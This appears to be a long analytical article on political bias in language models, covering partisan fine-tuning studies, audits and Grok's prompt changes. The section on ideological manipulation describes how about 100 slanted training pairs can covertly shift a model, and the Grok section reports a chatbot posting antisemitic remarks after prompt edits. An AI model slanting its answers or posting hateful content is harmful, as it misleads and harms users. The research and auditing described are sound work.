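Small models may be worse at showing a political lean, as Gemma 3 1B was on the Political Compass Test, so a larger model could look more left-wing just because it answers more coherently. This is less likely to explain why the Llama 3 models were about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size.

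### The developer's country

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked the models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using simple prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model read its description and rated the writer's view of the person from "very negative" to "very positive".

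The ratings varied with the language of the prompt and the developer's region. Chinese models prompted in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models prompted in English did, and rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with progressive values more highly than xAI's Grok did, and the ratings from Alibaba's Qwen were more internationalist than those from Baidu's model.

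The evidence does not fully support the title. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' ideology, and they say they did not try to identify what caused the differences. Training text, tuning or local law could each have produced them. The effects of region and size are also hard to separate, because the two models from Arab countries, which stood out most, had only 30 billion and 9 billion parameters. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the differences may be in the ratings rather than the descriptions.

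Exler and colleagues found no effect of a model's national origin, but they tested only one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. They compared it with S1, an American model of similar size, which was 1.8 points further left. S1's developers built it by further training a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the pair is a poor test of origin.

The two findings are also about different subjects. A Chinese model could answer questions about German taxes much as an American one does and still describe a Hong Kong activist differently. *IssueBench* found a similar pattern, with Qwen differing from the other models mainly on Chinese politics. The developer's country may therefore matter most on issues where its government has a strong position, while the general left lean appears in models from several countries.

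Tuning has the most direct evidence of these explanations, because a base model and its tuned version share a developer, size and original training text. But outsiders rarely see the examples a company used for tuning, so they can't tell which ones changed the model's opinions, or whether anyone intended the change.

### Training a model to take a side

Someone who wants a partisan model can choose those examples deliberately. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) did this with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For the right-wing version, they started with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a largely conservative audience. For the left-wing version, they started with posts from Reddit forums associated with the Democrats. They then used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to filter out posts that were of poor quality or didn't fit the intended ideology.

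They then built three kinds of training data:

1. Llama 3 70B wrote an instruction to which each post could be the reply. This produced usable pairs, but the posts were often badly argued and inconsistent in style.
2. Llama 3 70B wrote a better-structured reply with the same politics, using the post only as a starting point.
3. Llama 3 70B wrote a second reply that contradicted the target ideology, to serve as the rejected answer.

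In one right-wing example, the instruction is to analyze President Biden's policies. The chosen reply describes "devastating consequences" and the rejected one describes positive consequences.

The third kind of data allows *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Let Δ(y) be the log probability of reply y under the new model minus its log probability under the original. For a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, training minimises

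−log σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. To save computing power, Agiza and colleagues used *LoRA*, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

They report that the method moved both models toward the chosen ideology. But Llama 3 70B wrote the replies, so the models learned its portrayal of a conservative or a liberal, which could be a caricature. The examples also taught more than opinions. In one, the chosen reply uses the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart to check whether information is credible, while the rejected reply uses *The New York Times* and the BBC. A model trained on such pairs might also answer factual questions differently.

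### How little data it takes, and how far it spreads

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that training on only 100 pairs of instructions and slanted replies was enough to shift a model's ideology, even on topics unrelated to those in the examples. The shift still occurred when slanted examples made up 2% of the training data. GPT-3.5, the more capable model, was easier to shift than Llama 2 7B.

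Feng and colleagues trained on much more text and mostly got small shifts, but they used different models and a different kind of data. An instruction paired with a reply shows a model how to answer a question, which a news article doesn't. Agiza and colleagues also found that training on unstructured text was an inefficient way to change a model's ideology.

This matters for developers who don't intend any political change. A company that trains a customer service model on 5,000 conversations could include 100 slanted ones without noticing, and testing the model only on the topics in those conversations might miss the effect. It is safer to ask the model a broad set of political questions before and after training.

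Developers should repeat the test in other languages, because training in English can also change a model's answers in languages absent from the training data. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) has a suitable design. It uses DPO and English party manifestos to move two multilingual models left or right, and measures their opinions in several Western languages before and after. This shows whether a model has separate opinions for each language, in which case only the English answers move, or something closer to a single shared set. The activation steering experiments favour a shared set, since directions found in English also moved answers in other languages.

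### Training on survey results

Partisan training moves a model toward one side. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, instead trained models to predict how any named group would answer survey questions. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew polls that aren't in OpinionQA, along with the answers of 22 American groups.

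For a question q and a group g, let p_H be the group's real opinion distribution and p_θ the model's distribution when the prompt names the group. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = E_{q,g} [ KL( p_H(· | q, g) ‖ p_θ(· | q, g) ) ],

where E_{q,g} is the average over all questions and groups, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the group to the model.

This direction of the divergence heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. If a group splits 70–30, a model that predicts 99–1 has a loss of 1.12 bits, while one that predicts 50–50 has a loss of only 0.12 bits. Training on only the most common answer would instead reward the model for moving toward 100–0.

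Suh and colleagues trained four base models and tested them on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of the 22 groups, so lower is better. "Best prompt" is the lowest distance among three persona prompts and one prompt with real answers as examples.

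| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

Without training, the smallest model was hardly better than giving every option an equal share. Training reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32–40% compared with the best prompt, less than the 32–46% that Suh and colleagues give in their summary. The trained models were still well short of perfect, since two samples of real people from the same group would differ by only about 0.03.

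The gains extended to groups missing from the training data, which included no age groups. For people aged 65 or over, the distance for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.195 to 0.115. Sampling differences alone would give a distance of 0.013, so training closed (0.195 − 0.115) / (0.195 − 0.013), or 44%, of the avoidable gap. For the 22 groups in the training data, it closed an average of 47%.

Such gains might only mean that the model had learned how Americans in general answer polls. To check, Suh and colleagues compared its predictions for people at one level of education with the real answers of people at other levels. The mismatch was larger when the levels were further apart, as it is between real groups, even though the training data included only two of the six levels. The model did not show this pattern before the further training.

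More data helped, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set gave 72–78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07, although this extrapolates far beyond anything they tested.

A model can also get better at guessing a group's most common answer without getting closer to the group's distribution of opinions. One of Suh and colleagues' comparison methods, Modular Pluralism, combines several models trained on different communities' text. It reduced errors about the most common answer on OpinionQA from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its distance from the groups' distributions was 0.285, far worse than if it had given every answer an equal share.

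*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with a larger mix of data. Three small models were trained on more than 44,000 interview dialogues and 400,000 survey records from several countries, including China and the United States, and then on specific survey tasks. The trained models predicted whether an individual's attitude was positive, neutral or negative with 55–57% accuracy, compared with 40–45% for the same models given a few examples in the prompt. But compared with prompt examples, training slightly reduced the distance between predicted and actual group distributions for one model and slightly increased it for the other two.

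### Correcting the percentages afterwards

Researchers who only need better estimates can correct the percentages a model gives without changing the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* fits a regression that predicts the real share for each answer from the model's share, then rescales the corrected shares for each question to add up to 1. This works with any chatbot because it doesn't need access to the weights.

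Suppose a model gives four ordered options 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, and the real shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. If the regression has learned the rule

corrected share = 0.15 + 0.4 × model's share,

the result is 39%, 23%, 23% and 15%. The alignment score rises from 0.82 to 0.91. But the rule sees only the numbers, so it treats the two 20% options alike and can't discover that one of them was the group's favourite. Much of the improvement comes from making an overconfident answer less extreme, and equal shares would have scored 0.88.

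Across 15 models, three surveys and three elicitation methods, the correction improved the alignment score in about 95% of cases, by 16.3% on average. It helped most when the shares came from repeated single answers and less when the model stated percentages. When the prompt named no group, Claude 3.5's stated percentages on OpinionQA scored 91.7 out of 100 both before and after the correction. One to ten survey results were often enough to fit the regression.

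The correction also lowered some groups' scores. In a global survey on science and health, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. Using the same correction for every group tends to help the groups that a model matches badly and hurt those it already matches well. The tests were also small, because the researchers kept only a tenth of the questions for testing, which is about four from OpinionQA and only one or two from the health survey.

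### How one person's answers fit together

Survey training and the correction both treat each question separately. A model could match the distribution of answers to every question and still get wrong how answers to different questions are related. In this invented example, 100 people answer yes or no to higher taxes and to stricter gun laws.

| Respondents | Yes to both | Taxes only | Guns only | No to both | Correlation |
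|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Model A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

In all three rows, 50 people support higher taxes and 50 support stricter gun laws, so both models have a perfect alignment score on both questions. But a party that wanted to know how many voters support both policies would get 25 from Model A and 50 from Model B, when the right answer is 40. Suh and colleagues' training objective would score these models the same, because each term in it involves only one question.

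*Beyond Marginal Distributions* examined this problem by comparing two ways of steering Phi-3-mini: a persona prompt and OpinionGPT, a set of LoRA adapters, each trained on one group's answers in Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. Both versions answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times for each of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives.

Question by question, the trained version was closer to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts made the answers too uniform, while the trained version's answers were often more varied than real people's.

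The researchers then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions that had ordered options, and compared these correlations with those in the survey. A score of 1 would mean that the same pairs of questions were most strongly correlated in both.

| Comparison | Trained adapters | Persona prompts | Two halves of the real survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.090 | 0.158 | 0.999 |
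| 12 broad topics | −0.018 | 0.240 | 0.997 |

Persona prompts did slightly better, but both methods did badly. The trained version did have a slightly smaller typical error in the size of the correlations between individual questions (0.638, compared with 0.679). One possible reason for its poor pattern is that its adapters were trained separately, which may have let the groups differ from one another in ways that real groups don't. Persona prompts use the same unchanged model for all ten groups.

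These correlations compare the average answers of ten groups, so they don't show whether the same person gives both answers. For instance, if conservatives are both more religious and prouder of their country than liberals, on average, the two averages rise together even if the most religious conservatives aren't the proudest. There are only ten groups, and they overlap, so a few unusual averages can change a correlation a lot.

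The experiment could not measure correlations within individuals because the model answered each question separately, so no simulated person answered more than one. The researchers suggest having each simulated respondent complete the whole questionnaire with its earlier answers visible, which would allow the same test on individuals.

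## Auditing the chatbots people use

The company behind a chatbot adds a system prompt to the model, and often web search and a memory of earlier conversations, and it can change any of these at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of their own products for political bias, and academics and journalists have run others. The results seem to conflict. OpenAI estimates that fewer than one ChatGPT reply in 10,000 shows any sign of political bias, but in a newspaper's test in 2026, 80% of the answers from an OpenAI model contained only left-leaning arguments.

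### OpenAI's five faults

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics from American party platforms and cultural disputes. The five range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. In the neutral prompt on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The angry liberal user complains about racist militarisation, and the angry conservative user describes an invasion and asks why the army isn't at the border.

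A version of GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- repeating and amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%, which would be a drop of 0.04 or 0.03 from those scores. Even the replies OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity did not score 0.

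A reply that flatters an angry conservative and one that flatters an angry liberal both raise the score, so it can't show whether a model leans left or right. OpenAI did find that angry liberal prompts led to more bias than angry conservative ones. But some of that difference may come from the subject, because the versions of a question don't always ask the same thing. In one set, the liberal prompt accuses conservatives of using "family values" to take away women's rights, the conservative one asks why young women think children are a curse, and the neutral one asks whether young mothers are happy.

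The estimate of one in 10,000 comes from applying the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. It is a share of all replies, including recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, one reply in 1,000 dealt with a political dispute, up to a tenth of those replies could be biased and the overall rate would still not exceed OpenAI's estimate. The test also leaves out replies that use web search, and its detailed results are for American English.

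### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic compares two replies instead of grading one. A tester asks the model for the same kind of help on opposite sides of an issue, such as an essay favouring Democratic health policy and another favouring Republican health policy, and a grader judges whether the model helped both sides equally. The model would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

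Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and direct questions about what the model would support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. The evaluation also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
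|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less reliable because the Claude models ran with their public system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic had recently updated Claude's prompt with instructions to be even-handed, and it notes that system prompts can noticeably change the result. The Claude scores therefore describe something close to the product people use, unlike the GPT-5 score, which describes the model without its usual instructions.

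Anthropic has continued to test for political bias in 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives.

### Companies grading themselves

Each company wrote its own definition of neutrality, trained its models toward that definition and then used one of those models as the grader. OpenAI built its test for training as well as measurement, and Anthropic has rewarded Claude for even-handed traits since early 2024. Good scores are partly a sign that the training worked. They don't show that an outsider would define neutrality the same way, or that the models are free of faults the grader can't recognise.

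Anthropic's results show little sign of crude favouritism, since its grader ranked two competitors' models above both of Anthropic's. Anthropic also had other models grade a sample, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgments. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

For comparison with those figures, two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The two companies' models also differed in what they counted. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap was over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

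A paired test must also allow for ordinary variation, since two long replies are never identical. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) address this in *Poli-Bias*, a study of international conflicts. They gave seven open models 5,600 pairs of prompts. Each pair described the same violation of international law with the aggressor and victim swapped. Some pairs named countries in conflict, such as Russia and Ukraine, while others named countries on good terms, such as France and Germany, or invented ones.

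A judge model scored each pair for five kinds of unequal treatment, giving a total between 0 and 15. One of the Qwen models averaged 4.96 for countries in conflict or tension and 2.85 for the friendly and invented countries, so more than half of the apparent bias was present even when there was no conflict to take sides in. All seven models scored higher for the countries in conflict or tension, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. Anthropic's test would be easier to interpret with a similar control, such as paired essays on a dispute with no political content.

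### Asking the users

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge how 24 models from eight companies answered 30 political questions. Participants compared replies head to head without being told which models wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people, about 18 each.

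*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' replies to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which advertises its Grok models as unbiased, had the second strongest. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

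The most useful part of this result is that both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, since Republicans alone might simply have disliked the answers. One reply, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that everyone deserves a second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Democrats can notice such omissions even if they agree with the conclusion.

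The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, and people then saw less slant, rated the replies as better and trusted them more. So a company can reduce perceived slant with a sentence or two in the system prompt, though Hall says some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh such perceptions. He also said in 2025 that AI couldn't yet predict users' perceptions accurately, which is a reason to be careful with both companies' graders. Surveys on this scale are too expensive to repeat for every new model.

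### The Washington Post's questions

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
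| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer. Like DeepSeek, it also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Claude presented both sides in the other 57% of its answers, and Gemini did so in the other 93%.

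These percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per model. If so, Claude and Grok differed by one answer, and only the large gaps, such as the one between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, deserve much weight.

The standard is also strict because an answer must include a right-leaning argument to count as balanced, whatever the question. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. That answer counts toward its 93%, but many people would not consider it an improvement. The Decoder similarly objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

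### Writing tasks in Swedish

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted *IssueBench*'s realistic writing requests to Swedish politics before the country's September 2026 election. It combined 107 policy proposals, 97 from three voting advice websites and 10 added by the researchers, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. Six models received 24,717 prompts each, 148,302 in total, and 146,350 of the replies were usable.

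Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. One of the six models tested was also a Gemini model. The researchers had prepared 540 texts for two people to check, but that work was unfinished. With neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

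That last result probably reflects the prompts more than the models' politics. The study's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a case in favour. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 for introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and 0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. The models therefore largely supported whichever proposal the prompt contained.

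Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the texts with the positions of the eight parties in parliament. The distance between a model and a party is

D = (1/97) Σᵢ |bᵢ − pᵢ|,

where bᵢ is the model's average score on issue i and pᵢ is the party's position, which can be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The table shows four of the parties, from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
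|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to every model, but only by a small margin, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the models as usually ending up near the middle of Swedish politics.

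The formula makes that result likely. Parties can't score 0, so a model that wrote balanced text on every issue would be at a distance of 1 from any party that took only mild positions and 2 from any party that took only strong ones. This would be true whichever side the party was on. All the distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92. A small distance from the Social Democrats may therefore partly reflect how mildly the websites recorded that party's views. The study gives good evidence that none of the models promotes a party, but weaker evidence that they are centrist.

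Grok's separate profile is harder to explain as mere agreement with the prompts, because it supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (1.92) but opposed a third legal gender (−0.46). On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. It was also more favourable than they were to banning burqas in public, deporting people for minor offences and imprisoning children. But a position can be conservative by one country's standards without being confined to one bloc, and the Social Democrats also fully opposed a third legal gender.

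### How the audits can all be right

The audits differ in what they asked, who judged the answers and what they counted as neutral.

| Audit | Prompts | Judge | Standard of neutrality | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 500 questions, from neutral to angry | GPT-5 | None of five faults | OpenAI's own rules |
| Anthropic | 1,350 mirrored pairs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Equal help for both sides | The other half of each pair |
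| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | 30 political questions | 10,007 Americans | No slant that users notice | American users of both parties |
| *The Washington Post* | Political questions | The newspaper's classification | Arguments from both sides | The American left and right |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 8,239 writing requests in three versions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Balanced text, no favoured party | Eight Swedish parties |

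A hypothetical chatbot might argue for abolishing the death penalty when asked whether a country should keep it, but write an equally good essay for either side on request. It would pass Anthropic's test on the pair of essays but count as left-leaning in the *Post*'s test. American users would probably notice the slant in its direct answer. In Sweden, the same answer would favour no party in parliament, because none of them wants the death penalty.

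In the Swedish study, all six models followed explicit instructions, writing in favour of the proposal 83–93% of the time when told it was good and against it 97–99% of the time when told it was bad. Asking a model for an answer also differs from asking it to write a text. Danish researchers asked chatbots in early 2026 to take positions on statements from candidate tests, and the headline of the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) calls the chatbots biased and unfit to give political advice. The Swiss comparison of a questionnaire with referendums showed how far a model's apparent position can move when both the task and the reference population change.

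OpenAI's results vary most between audits. Its models had the strongest slant in the user ratings and the *Post*'s test, but the most balanced text in the Swedish study. The audits tested different versions on different kinds of request in different languages, so it isn't possible to tell which difference mattered most. Running the *Post*'s questions in Swedish, or the Swedish writing tasks on American issues with the same model, would narrow down the explanation.

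Google's results are more consistent. Its models had the least perceived slant of any company's in 2025, the highest score in Anthropic's test, and by far the most two-sided answers in the *Post*'s. Ranking first under three different judges and three standards is better evidence of balance on American questions than any one of the scores.

An audit can also score political slant together with other failures. In May 2026 the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. A chatbot could therefore fail the test without favouring either party. None of these audits follows a user over weeks of conversation, during which the chatbot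 may learn the user's politics and adapt.

### Grok and deliberate steering

Most companies say they want neutral products. However, Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, notes in Chalmers University of Technology's summary that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. That makes Grok the clearest case of a developer trying to steer a widely used chatbot toward particular political views.

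Some of the changes are public, because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok's account on X was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised. It blamed a separate update, which was active for 16 hours. That update had brought back old instructions telling the bot to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. The Decoder blames xAI's neglect of safety rules, combined with users trying to provoke such replies.

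The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest that it is difficult to steer a model with a general instruction. "Don't be afraid to offend" doesn't mention Jews, Hitler or any policy, so its effect depends on what the model associates with people who talk that way and on what users ask. Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without permission. A single edit to a system prompt can change replies for every user at once, before anyone has tested it.

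Outside measurements show a partial and uneven shift to the right in Grok. Americans in the 2025 ratings still saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that Grok was the only one to change markedly as politics in Washington changed. In the *Post*'s test a year later, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers were still more common. On transgender rights, it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's.

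The Decoder infers that someone deliberately intervened on that topic. The match with Musk's views makes this plausible, and the Swedish results fit it, since Grok differed most from the others on gender, migration and crime. But the tests record only Grok's answers, and training on posts from X, where those subjects are prominent, could produce the same pattern. Determining which explanation is right would require xAI's training records.

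Grok's 96% in Anthropic's test is compatible with all of this. The test used an earlier version of Grok and measured whether it helps both sides equally when asked, which a model with strong opinions can do.

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers to the *Post* contained only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many subjects because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their output, which may also explain Arya's answers. A company that starts from such a model has to retrain it thoroughly or accept that its instructions will cover only the topics the company thought of.

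### The US government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means being a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas; the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

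In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall objected that the administration's effort did not yet explain how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid becoming censorship. The White House budget office then issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user instructions and a way to report bad output. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract for breaking the rules may also have to pay for removing its model.

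These rules apply to government purchases and don't restrict what companies offer the public, but they still give companies a commercial reason to publish good scores. Fortune described Anthropic's test as a response to a political climate in which the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

None of the audits measures what the order prohibits, because they test answers and the order is about what developers intend and disclose. A left-leaning default like the one users of both parties noticed in 2025 might not break the neutrality principle if nobody intended it. A deliberate slant could also comply if the developer published the instruction that caused it. An agency that wants balanced answers would have to specify its own questions, judges and passing score in the contract.
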